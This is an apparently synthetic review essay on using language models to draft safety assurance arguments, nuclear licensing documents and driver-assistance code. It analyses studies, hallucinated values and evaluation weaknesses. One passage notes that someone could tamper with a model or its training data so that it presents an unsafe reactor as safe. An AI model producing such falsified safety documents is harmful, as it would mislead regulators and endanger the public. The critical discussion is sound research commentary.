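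Sivakumar and colleagues calculated their text scores with a neural network, which captures more of the meaning than counting words does. High scores can still be misleading, as they were for the HAZOP worksheets. In Sivakumar and colleagues' study, the text scores were high but the human ratings were only moderate, and the researchers advised using several measures.

Similarity scores can show whether a model has followed a pattern and used the right terms, and which of two prompts brings its output closer to the reference. A very low score is a good reason to look more closely. But similarity scores cannot establish that an argument is sound, which requires that its claims are true, its evidence exists and the evidence supports the claims. To check those things, someone has to examine the system and its test reports.

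The results also depend heavily on the choice of method. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) reused Sivakumar and colleagues' 32 generated cases and calculated an average cosine similarity of 0.04, compared with almost 0.9 in the original study.

The researchers were mainly interested in the structure of the arguments. They treated each argument as a graph, with elements as points and the connections between them as links, and trained neural networks to tell human arguments from generated ones. The best networks classified 97% of the test arguments correctly and had an F1 of 0.98. The researchers conclude that generated arguments have a different hierarchy from human ones, and suggest using such a detector to flag arguments for closer inspection.

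There are several reasons to be cautious about this result:

- The test set had 61 generated arguments and 11 human ones. A program that answered "generated" every time would have been right 85% of the time, with an F1 of 0.92.
- Of the 46 human arguments in the whole dataset, 39 came from a single drone project and used a different format from GSN. None of the generated arguments did. The networks may have learned to recognise the format.
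- The generated arguments came as text without links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them. As they acknowledge, the networks may have picked up traces of that step.

They also report that generated arguments capture content better than structure. For the cases from Odu and colleagues, 75% of the human-written elements had a match in the generated version, but the F1 score for links was only 0.50. The 75% is hard to interpret because the published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match. Under that formula, a generated argument with as many elements as the original would score 100% regardless of its content.

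Knowing who wrote an argument doesn't show whether it is sound. Ikhwantri and Marijan make the same point, and present their method as a diagnostic tool that does not judge an argument's logic.

### The NASA review

Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center, surveyed the field in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They had noticed enthusiasm for AI in certification, including a statement in the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap that software could generate certification documents automatically. They wanted to know whether any scientific evidence supported this enthusiasm.

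Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Some proposed more than one use. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language. Twelve cited better results as a reason for using models, and six cited lower cost. Only eight described a study of whether the idea works, and Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds.

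**Knowledge checks** ask the model questions about the notation. Four works used them, and the review's main example is recognisably the York group's 19 questions. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals publicly available online. They also see a reification fallacy, in which the researchers mistake a representation for the thing itself. A model can correctly answer that GSN draws evidence as a circle and still be unable to judge whether a dry track is good enough for testing a brake.

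**Replication checks** ask the model to reproduce something people have already written. Six works did this. Besides attempts to recreate arguments, they include one in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman have several objections:

- The examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen.
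- The examples were small arguments from academic papers. Real safety work involves a great deal that they leave out, as a look at DO-178C or the other aviation standards shows.
- A safety argument "is not a big tree". A model that draws a similar diagram hasn't necessarily made a similar case.

They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability "that generalizes to full safety arguments for any domain".

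**Comparative studies** test which model or prompt does best. They can help people refine a technique, but the best of several models may still not be good enough. These studies also usually score the output against a human reference, so they have the same weaknesses as replication checks.

Graydon and Lehman also worry more generally that language models produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Models reproduce patterns from their training data, but these patterns aren't principles and don't include information about where they apply. Graydon and Lehman therefore expect models to handle unusual cases poorly and to copy the faults in existing safety cases. For example, when they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which in this field means programmable electronic systems, the AI-generated answer treated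 the term as personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves.

Human supervision is the obvious remedy, but supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman say that we don't know how well people do it. The review lists 14 questions about how well people and the model perform together. Some are about whether engineers will still notice evidence or arguments against a claim, look for more evidence when they need it, and realise when a peculiarity of the system makes the usual evidence unsuitable. Others are about whether the system's design will suffer and whether certification will cost less overall.

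Engineers could also get help from sources other than a language model. If models are useful because they have absorbed common argument patterns, engineers could use those patterns directly, along with a checklist of defeaters. A model that saves typing may not save much money, because the expensive part of a safety argument is the thinking.

They conclude that the studies so far "have not demonstrated efficacy", that there are good reasons to think the practice could reduce safety or fail to cut costs, and that the tools remain experimental.

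### Replies, and what stronger models change

The York researchers had already conceded part of Graydon and Lehman's criticism. Sivakumar and colleagues wrote that their test cases were small and that experts must stay involved. Odu and colleagues recommended that a model write the first draft and an expert correct it. This doesn't answer the criticism, because neither study measured whether an expert writes a better argument with a model's draft than without one.

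The York researchers could have used their results to make a stronger case that GPT-4o wasn't repeating its training data. Four of the five arguments in the pattern study came from papers published between 2017 and 2021, so GPT-4o could well have seen them. Yet when it was given only the name of the system, its arguments were nothing like the published ones. If it had memorised them, it should have done better, although a pattern in the prompt might have helped it recall them. It couldn't have memorised the Apollo safety case, because the researchers wrote that themselves.

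The researchers also tried to get larger examples. They contacted developers of safety cases, usually without success, because companies treat the documents as confidential.

At a meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2025), one speaker pointed out that current safety arguments are often large, informal and full of errors, and that models make them easy to analyse. This is fair, since nobody has shown that arguments written by people alone are reliable either. Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, responded to the NASA review by arguing that models can draft safety documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. That would prevent invented certificates like those in the X-ray case, but a genuine test report might still not support the claim it is cited for.

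Newer systems do start from engineering data:

- Zambou Zambou (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center, trained a small Llama model to turn a safety analysis and a system description into a GSN argument. The training examples came largely from a bigger Llama model. He tested it on three subsystems of an autonomous vehicle and found that the arguments corresponded well to the inputs, but warned that the testing was limited and that larger projects would probably reveal more errors.
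- Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024), in *SmartGSN*, turned the York group's pattern method into an online tool. They tested how well it recognises known patterns in existing arguments. It found nearly all of them with a similarity threshold of 0.4 and none with a threshold of 0.8.
- *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) combines agents with document retrieval. Its industrial use case is compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.
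- *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that ties a model's output to evidence.

The York experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all of which are now well behind the best models. Some of Graydon and Lehman's objections have weakened as a result. The pattern and Apollo studies capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, a few pages of text, which is far too short for a 500-page safety case. Current models can work through far more material, look things up and revise what they write. They are also less likely to make mistakes such as confusing electronics with protective gloves. But better general ability doesn't guarantee good safety judgement. In the SAFARI tests of hazard analysis, GPT-5.5 picked the right integrity level less than half the time.

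The training data objection is stronger for newer models, which are more likely to have been trained on published examples, including the York group's own online references. Researchers who want a fair test will have to keep writing new safety cases or persuade companies to share confidential ones.

Most of the other objections apply however strong the model is. A quiz on notation tests only knowledge of notation. Even a perfect match with a reference doesn't show that a safety argument is sound. Only an experiment with engineers can show how well they supervise a draft, or whether a checklist would have helped them just as much.

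Graydon and Lehman claim that thinking is the hard part and can't be automated. This is partly a prediction about models, and they don't demonstrate it. They would be wrong if a model could reliably work out why a piece of evidence is insufficient. Whether engineers should let such a model do the thinking is a separate question.

### Writing as a way of understanding

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes three situations. In the first, people produce a good safety case because the struggle teaches them something about the system. In the second, they produce a good one despite the struggle, which comes only from handling large and awkward documents. In the third, they struggle and still produce a bad one.

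He considers understanding central to a safety case's purpose. He interprets a principle of Britain's nuclear regulator to mean that a safety case is a way to show that the operator understands the plant. He also recalls once preferring the "worse" of the safety reports he was judging, presumably because it showed more understanding. He argues that someone who sees a safety case only as a document will automate different things from someone who sees it as a record of understanding.

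If a model takes over the effort that produces understanding, the safety case plausibly loses part of its purpose. Suppose an engineer is writing the argument for the emergency brake and reaches the assumption that the hazard analysis contains all credible hazards. She has to ask herself how she knows this, and she might go back to the control structure and notice that it doesn't include the driver. If a model had written the assumption for her in good GSN, she might have accepted it without checking.

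However, the inference depends on where the understanding comes from. If the team learned what it needed during the design and the hazard analysis, writing the argument only records what people already know, and automating it loses little. Automation also loses little if the company pays a consultant to write the safety case, since the engineers who understand the brake would not have written it anyway.

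Working with a model can also produce understanding. Diemert and Weber got new ideas about their water heater from checking ChatGPT's answers. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to a published safety argument, and found that the dialogue supported understanding but could also displace actual thinking and was "somewhat addictive". These are the impressions of a few experts who were paying close attention, and an engineer with a deadline may not be as careful.

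It is also hard to tell the two kinds of effort apart in advance. Bloomfield and his collaborator John Rushby have worked on a tool that assembles arguments from "theories", general rules that engineers write for breaking a type of claim into smaller ones. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. Bloomfield calls the rest of the work "knitting", but he also notes that editorial problems sometimes lead to eureka moments. For example, an engineer who can't find the right wording for a claim may discover that the claim is false.

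So the inference holds for only some parts of the work. Renumbering goals, redrawing diagrams and updating document references rarely teach anyone much. Engineers learn more from choosing what to argue and deciding whether the evidence is enough. If a model makes those choices and nothing else in the project forces the engineers to think them through, the company can have a good safety case for a system that its staff don't fully understand. This becomes a problem when someone wants to change the braking threshold and has to know which claims will no longer hold.

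An experiment could measure whether engineers understand a system less well when they edit a generated safety argument than when they write their own. Two teams would get the same system, and one would write the argument while the other edited a generated draft. The researchers would then change the system and ask both teams what the change affects, without letting them consult their documents. Assessors can already ask engineers such questions, and they will have more reason to as models improve, because a convincing safety case is much weaker evidence that the engineers understand the system if a model could have written it.

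## Reactor safety documents drafted with AI

Anyone who wants to run a new reactor in the United States must first convince the government in writing that it will be safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) authorises experimental ones at its own sites. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that NRC staff spent more than 250,000 hours reviewing an application from NuScale, which designs small reactors, and evaluated about two million pages. A 2025 executive order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

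In early 2026, two DOE-backed teams published results from using language models to write some of this paperwork. Unlike the York group's safety arguments, these were the kind of documents a regulator has to read, and the models started from engineering records.

### One chapter for a test reactor

DOE's Idaho National Laboratory has converted the containment building of an old experimental reactor into a test facility called DOME, where companies will be able to test reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. Such a facility needs a preliminary documented safety analysis before construction is complete. This document describes the plant and its safety systems, analyses hazards and accidents, and explains how the operator will manage safety.

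Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool draft the first chapter of a reactor safety document. The chapter describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case. They assumed that DOME would host a hypothetical high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The tool was a pre-release version, and it ran GPT-4o because the government's cloud didn't yet offer a newer model. Their report has the same title as the plan for their trial.

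GPT-4o had no knowledge of this reactor from its training, so the tool used retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The team uploads engineering documents, such as system descriptions, calculations and a failure modes analysis. The software cuts them into chunks of about 1,200 tokens, each repeating the last 180 tokens of the one before.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.
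3. For each section of the chapter, the software turns the request into a list of numbers too, and finds the chunks that match it best.
4. It adds those chunks to the prompt, and GPT-4o writes the section.

This gives the model facts it would otherwise lack, but a chunk can resemble the request without answering it. The model can also use information that isn't in the chunks it receives.

An orchestrator agent splits up the job, a research agent searches the documents, a writing agent drafts each section in several passes, and a review agent checks the draft. The team also connected the tool to the laboratory's engineering database and instructed the research agent to search it before concluding that information was unavailable.

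### The comparison with chatbots

The team gave the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to ChatGPT and Claude. They scored the three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
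| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The worst error was in the leakage limit for the containment building. The design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second in a pressure test, but the Microsoft tool's draft gave 10,500, a number that appears in none of the sources. Under the draft's limit, a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass a test it should fail.

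ChatGPT's version left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. It still got full marks for factual correctness because that score, like precision, does not count omissions.

Even Claude's perfect score may be too high. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote its description of the reactor protection system as an example of good technical detail. The description says the system uses two-out-of-four voting, so it acts when any two of four channels agree, but then lists only three channels, A, B and C. The design documents may explain this, perhaps with a fourth channel elsewhere, or they may contain the same inconsistency, but a careful reviewer would at least have asked about it.

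The comparison covered only one section, but the newer models were clearly better. Much of the trial's bad output can therefore be attributed to GPT-4o, which was due to be replaced by GPT-5.1 on the government cloud at the end of March 2026.

### Changing the retrieval settings

The team also generated the same section many times while changing one retrieval setting at a time:

- **Chunk size:** 600 tokens gave the most technical detail. With 2,400, the draft repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word.
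- **Overlap between chunks:** With none, the draft didn't reliably reach the structures at the end of the outline. With 360 tokens, it repeated its own introduction.
- **Neighbouring chunks:** Adding one chunk on either side of each match worked best. With two, the draft contained placeholders for dimensions that someone would have to look up.
- **Chunks per document:** With a maximum of one, the draft was generic. With eight, it described more subsystems but also included the unfilled blank "[Facility Name]".
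- **Minimum relevance:** At 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as a secondary control centre, with no clear basis in the documents. At 100%, it lost real details, such as the wind and snow loads.

The last result is the most useful because it suggests that loose matching produces richer text but also more invented content. The evidence for all of these patterns is thin, though. A single draft per setting can't separate the effect of the setting from chance. The team generated three drafts per setting only when it tested neighbouring chunks, and the three drafts made without neighbours varied a lot.

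### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter and found that some of its content applied to other reactors. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which are not part of this gas-cooled reactor's safety design. It also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the building can accommodate only 20 megawatts. One reviewer thought the model might be generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors.

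The chapter also contained few numbers and no tables or figures, and didn't make clear which systems were important to safety. One reason is that the reactor is hypothetical, so some values, such as the shutdown margin, weren't final. Another is that the embedding model couldn't process tables or images, where engineers put many of their numbers.

Other faults came from the software. The tool wrote each section separately, and the feature for checking the whole document wasn't working, so sections repeated each other and defined the same acronyms again. Sometimes the agents reached their turn limit in the middle of a discussion, and parts of their conversation ended up in the chapter, where reviewers found first-person comments on the work so far.

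Anyone would notice a stray conversation between agents. The 10,500 is more dangerous because it looks like any other number.

### Where the 50% comes from

Despite these faults, the analysts considered the chapter an acceptable first draft. They estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand.

Sinha Roy and colleagues report no timings of analysts finishing the chapter from the draft or writing it from scratch. Their abstract accurately says that the tool "is expected to" halve the effort, but a later section refers to a "demonstrated" reduction that expert review had "validated". The trial plan, which the laboratory first issued in September 2025 and revised in March 2026, also gives a potential saving of up to 50% in both writing and regulatory review.

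The planned test was much stricter than the one that took place. Reviewers independent of the original authors would compare the draft, section by section, with the safety analysis that DOE had approved for DOME. They would score it against a checklist that included time to completion. DOE staff would then conduct a mock review, and the trial would count as a success if the document met DOE's acceptance criteria.

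The team ended up using a new template. The approved analysis follows an older one with a very different structure, so the team could not compare the draft with it directly. The February report includes no mock review either. The laboratory still plans to use the tool on a second test facility, LOTUS, and could time the work properly there.

### 208 pages in a day

The second demonstration used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian had converted the preliminary safety analysis for the same generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. The 208-page document took one day to generate. According to DOE, a team of people typically needs four to six weeks.

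Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the document was chapter 5 of an application and that Gordian also had the safety analyses for the Idaho site and for DOME, federal regulations and the NRC's public document database. Like the Microsoft tool, Gordian uses retrieval. Experts wrote "skill modules", instructions that specify what each section needs, match DOE's requirements to the NRC's, and require the model to cite its sources and check its own work.

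The one day doesn't include writing those modules or checking the output. Suppose each page has ten statements to check and each check takes two minutes. With these invented numbers, checking all 208 pages would take one person about 69 hours, or nearly two working weeks. That's much longer than a day, but still much less than a month of a team's time.

One expert judged the result on accuracy, missing information, consistency, and grammar and structure. DOE reported that the document showed "quality, rigor, and depth", and a DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", the first issued version. Neither account includes an error count.

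The spokesperson did say that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's coolant normally stays below 750 °C and must never exceed 900 °C. An application that gave 900 °C as the top of the normal range would appear to allow operation with no margin. Both numbers would be in the source documents, so a check that only looks for unsupported numbers would miss the error. This weakness is hard to reconcile with DOE's statement that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

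DOE also praised Gordian for identifying missing information in the source documents. If Gordian does this reliably, it could be more useful than the typing it saves, but DOE did not report how many gaps it missed.

Much of the evaluation was still to come. DOE planned an agent to check documents against NRC guidance, a rubric to grade confidence in Gordian's performance, and a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. It also planned a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing companies. That would be a better test than a preliminary analysis of a reactor that doesn't exist.

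### Restating an analysis and performing one

Idaho National Laboratory (2025) stated in its announcement of its work with Microsoft that the tool "does not perform analyses on the documents". The tool puts existing material into a licensing document, which people then verify.

Restating an analysis means moving results that someone has already worked out into another document. Performing one means deciding which accidents to consider, calculating what would happen in each, and judging whether the margins are large enough. They go wrong in different ways:

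| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 10,500 instead of 5,500 | Compare with the source |
| Material from another design | Boric acid control in a gas-cooled reactor | Ask for the source, or know the design |
| Lost qualifier | A safety limit given as an operating value | Read the source passage, not just the number |
| Invented or wrong reference | A citation to a table that lacks the value | Open the reference |
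| Unnoticed gap | An accident that nobody analysed | Repeat part of the analysis |

A model that only restates existing material can make any of the first four errors, but a reviewer can find them by checking the source documents. The last error is the main danger when a model performs the analysis itself, because the reviewer may have no source to compare the analysis with. It can also occur in restated text, since a gap in the original will reappear in the copy.

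Another Idaho team produced good examples of how retrieval goes wrong. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, wanted to draft requests to amend the licences of existing reactors. They tested a small Microsoft model, Phi-3, on about 7,000 pages about the Farley nuclear plant, and found four types of failure:

- The software retrieved the wrong document. Asked for the design pressure of the containment, the model replied that it didn't know.
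- The model gave the right pressure, 54 pounds per square inch, but cited a table that doesn't contain it.
- The software retrieved irrelevant text, and the model answered from its training instead.
- The model answered correctly that a spray system lowers the pressure, but explained the abbreviation MSLB, "main steam-line break", as "minor stationary leak".

Mapes and colleagues blame the wrong table reference on the source document, which they say contains the same mistake. The source sentence says that the calculated peak pressure is below the design pressure, "as shown in table 6.2-6". This could mean that the table shows the calculated peak, in which case the source is right and the model lost the distinction between the two pressures. Someone checking the draft quickly would probably miss the error because 54 and the table number appear in the same sentence.

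When the model answers from its training rather than from the retrieved documents, it undermines the main reason for using retrieval. Readers who know that a tool retrieves documents will tend to assume that its answers come from them. The model answered from its training despite instructions to admit uncertainty.

Retrieval also didn't significantly improve drafts of a whole amendment request, as measured by their cosine similarity to the real document. More advanced models answered some questions with up to 100% accuracy, but small changes to the prompt could still produce wrong answers.

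Gordian's conversion is mostly restating, but it also requires some new analysis. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements, and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Suppose a company tests a reactor in the Idaho desert and wants to build the next one beside a river. A model can copy the Idaho accident analysis into the new application, but someone has to work out whether a flood would change the result. A fluent copy could make it look as though that work had already been done.

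### Models on both sides of the review

The NRC uses language models too. The agency is piloting an internal generative AI tool in its review of an application for a new enrichment facility, according to its *Licensing Efficiencies* page. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. In June 2026 the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said AI was shortening reviews. Graham (2026) put the saving at months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

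Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, an Argonne National Laboratory presentation, proposes going further and using AI in the exchanges between applicant and regulator. He projects that this would cut the time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. Like Idaho's 50%, these figures are forecasts.

Using models both to draft and to review applications could help with some errors. People are bad at tedious work like comparing every number in a 208-page chapter with its source, and a reviewer's tool could well have caught the leak rate error if it had access to the original design document. It might have missed the error if it only compared the application with precedents, since 10,500 could be normal for another building. Models may also miss the same errors, particularly if the applicant and the reviewer use the same one.

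Automated checks become less informative when applicants can run them first. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, a Microsoft presentation to the NRC, offers one product for both drafting applications and checking them against regulations before submission. DOE's planned reviewing agent would also check drafts against NRC guidance. These checks should remove many trivial mistakes. But if an applicant revises a document until it passes, a similar check by the NRC adds little evidence that the reactor is safe.

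Easier drafting could also lead applicants to submit more text, which would make reviewers more dependent on models to read it. The NRC's written questions to applicants take time, but they help its staff find out whether the applicant understands the plant. If one model drafts the questions and another drafts the answers, the exchange will be faster, but the staff will learn less from it.

### The critics and the replies

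The most detailed criticism comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the companies have misunderstood what licensing is for. They say the documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Bloomfield makes a similar argument about safety cases.

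They criticise a Microsoft proposal in which the user asks the model to describe a diagram from a licence renewal application and to adapt a table for a different project. They argue that someone who needs that kind of help wouldn't be qualified to work on nuclear licensing. The later Idaho trial gives their argument some support. Nuclear safety specialists reviewed the tool's output there, but the people who ran it weren't specialists, which Sinha Roy and colleagues present as a point in its favour.

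Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that models are too inaccurate. They cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. This part of their case is weaker. The study tested models that are now out of date and had no documents to consult. The reliability of a safety system is also a different quantity from the share of correct sentences in a draft that experts will revise.

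Their argument about checking is stronger. Even experts have trouble finding subtle errors in convincing text, partly because of automation bias, so they expect that careful review would probably take longer than writing the documents without AI. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The study covered programmers using early-2025 tools, so the result may not apply to licensing engineers today. Still, the study timed people at work, which neither DOE demonstration did for the whole job.

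Using AI to draft reactor safety documents also creates a security problem. Someone who tampered with a model or its training data could make it produce documents that falsely present a reactor as safe, or could use it to extract sensitive design information. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute says the government should ban generative AI from nuclear permitting altogether.

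DOE responds that experts remain in charge, describing an approach in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. It also attributes the incompleteness of Gordian's output to the incomplete documents Gordian received. That is a fair explanation for missing values, but it wouldn't explain confusing a limit with an operating range. An industry commentary in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* accepts that models can make mistakes, "but so can we", and argues that models let engineers tackle repetitive work that is currently out of reach.

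People do copy numbers wrongly, and nobody in these trials measured how often. But their mistakes tend to differ from a language model's. An engineer who has spent two years on a gas-cooled reactor might mistype its leak rate, but she is very unlikely to write that it has a boric acid system. Reviewers who are used to human mistakes may not look for errors like that one.

Neither side knows how long it takes to turn a generated draft into a document that experts would sign, or how many errors remain. DOE could find out by giving two teams the same reactor and reviewers, letting only one team use a model, and planting a few errors in the sources. A ban would be premature before such a test, especially a ban that also covered using models to search for inconsistencies. It would also be premature to build a project's schedule around a 50% saving.

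### What regulators have said

The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators do not seem to have published specific rules for AI-written submissions. Under the ordinary US rule, an applicant is responsible for everything in its application, whether a person or an AI wrote it. DOE is seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a similar view. In its paper on a pro-innovation approach to AI, ONR describes its rules as technology-neutral and allows companies to use AI if they can adequately justify it. In May 2026, ONR (2026) published the results of a seven-month project on AI with the nuclear industry. However, the project covered image and video analysis, not drafting, and its findings aren't a formal regulatory position.

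The nuclear industry still lacks guidance on using AI to draft safety documents. In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard advised ONR that the industry needs agreed principles for using AI to generate evidence for safety cases. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, also asks in a strategy document for guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases. ONR (2025) itself planned a phase of "AI-enhanced drafting" in its revision of the Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge companies' safety submissions.

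A joint paper on AI by Canada's regulator, ONR and the NRC sorts AI systems by how autonomously they act and how serious their failures would be. ONR has used this scheme to choose projects. A drafting tool is hard to place in the scheme because it has little autonomy and controls nothing in the plant, but a wrong limit in an approved document could affect the plant for decades. Adelard similarly says that a system that only advises operators can still be high-risk if it misleads them. It also puts "plausible but wrong" errors in the category it considers hardest to detect.

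No applicant seems to have publicly said that a model wrote its application to the NRC, though some may already have used models without mentioning it. Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory have proposed two pilots: a licence renewal for Idaho State University's small training reactor and an application for a microreactor from the company Radiant.

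## Driver-assistance code written by language models

Engineers can run code to see what it does, whereas a wrong leak rate in a licensing chapter stays until someone checks it. Several teams have therefore had a language model write a driver-assistance function, run it in a simulator and repair it, with no engineer involved until the end.

### A loop of code, simulation and repair

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, describe a prototype from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg. They tested it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and on an evasive manoeuvre, which changes lane without asking the driver when braking can't prevent a collision. The evasive manoeuvre was their main test because a model may have memorised cruise control code, which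 is plentiful online, while code for evasive manoeuvres is much scarcer.

The loop works like this:

1. An engineer describes the function in ordinary language and supplies traffic scenarios with criteria for passing them.
2. The software puts the description into a fixed prompt that lists the available commands, such as `switch_lane(1)` for one lane to the left and `switch_lane(-1)` for one to the right. The model writes a controller in Python.
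3. A simulator called esmini runs the controller in every scenario and logs the position and speed of each vehicle.
4. A script turns the logs into sentences, because the model couldn't reliably interpret the tables. One report stated that the car had hit another vehicle after 13.3 seconds, at 33.33 metres per second.
5. If the controller failed a scenario, the model gets a second prompt containing the code, the scenario descriptions and the report, and writes a corrected version.
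6. The software keeps whichever version has passed the most scenarios so far. It then starts again from scratch, unless a version has passed them all or the loop has reached its limit.

There were seven scenarios for the evasive manoeuvre:

| Scenario | What happens | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | At 120, 80 or 40 km/h, another car overtakes, cuts in and brakes at once | Change lane |
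| 4 | The same at 108 km/h, with a stationary vehicle further ahead in the left lane | Avoid both vehicles |
| 5 | The same at 108 km/h, with a vehicle alongside in the left lane | Avoid both vehicles |
| 6 | The road is empty | Stay in lane |
| 7 | A vehicle passes in the opposite direction | Stay in lane |

In the first three scenarios, the other car is only 0.4 seconds ahead when it starts braking, less than the 0.75 seconds that a UN regulation assumes a skilled driver needs to react. The researchers also kept the simulated car at a constant speed, so it could avoid a collision only by steering. Scenarios 6 and 7 test for unintended lane changes, which are this function's equivalent of unintended braking.

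### Results and what the experts thought

The researchers started the loop 20 times for each model and function, with at most one repair per start. These are the numbers of controllers that passed every scenario:

| Model | Cruise control, first version | Cruise control, after repair | Evasive manoeuvre, first version | Evasive manoeuvre, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
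| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-r1 32B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the results of the repairs are still instructive. GPT-4 first succeeded completely at the evasive manoeuvre on the 13th start, when a controller that had passed four scenarios passed all seven after one repair. But six other repairs made the controllers worse, leaving three that wouldn't run at all and three that crashed in some scenarios. Of the remaining 14 repairs, only five increased the number of scenarios passed.

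Nouri and colleagues conclude that repairing a failed controller is better than discarding it. For cruise control, 5 of 14 repairs succeeded, compared with 6 of 20 first attempts. But at the first-attempt rate, 14 new attempts would have produced about four successes, so the difference could easily be chance.

They then showed a recorded demonstration to 11 experts at two carmakers, who had 12 years of experience on average. Seven called the tool very useful and the other four useful. Eight said it would save developers effort. However, the experts had only watched a video, and nobody timed an engineer working with the tool.

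The experts were more positive about generated code than the research literature is. Three who had reviewed such code disagreed that it was hard to understand, and one found it easier than code written by people. None agreed that it was needlessly complex. They all agreed that models misinterpret specialist terms, such as those in the safety standards. They pointed out that people also write incorrect and unsafe code, and suggested using the same tests and reviews for generated and human-written code. One warned that a model lacks information about the larger system in which the function will operate, so its code may deviate from the intended goal.

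The prototype was meant to turn an early description of a function into something engineers can run, so that they notice contradictions and gaps in the description. It wasn't meant to produce code for cars, and seven scenarios may be enough for its purpose.

### Typical faults

The companion study *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) used the same six models without the repair step and added two simpler functions, braking above a set speed and moving to the right when another vehicle is in the lane. Its first-attempt results for cruise control and the evasive manoeuvre match those above, so the two papers probably report the same runs and don't independently confirm each other.

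GPT-4 got the braking function right in all 20 attempts and the lane change in 18. The other models got braking right 4 to 17 times, but only DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral ever got the lane change right. DeepSeek-r1, the best of the open models on braking, produced no working cruise control. A good score on an easy function therefore does not reliably predict a good score on a harder one.

The paper gives the braking function's speed limit as 10 m/s², which is an acceleration. If the prompt contained the same error, GPT-4 ignored it all 20 times. That helped here, but an engineer would want to know that the requirement was wrong.

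The researchers also catalogued the faults, to help people who review generated code:

| Fault | Example | How it could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of the interface | The code reads `position[0]`, although the prompt gives the name `s` | The program crashes when it runs |
| A different strategy | The controller reverses the car's speed instead of braking | A check of the commands, not just of whether the car slows down |
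| Too large a manoeuvre | A lane change in two steps becomes two lane changes, and the car leaves the road | Simulation |
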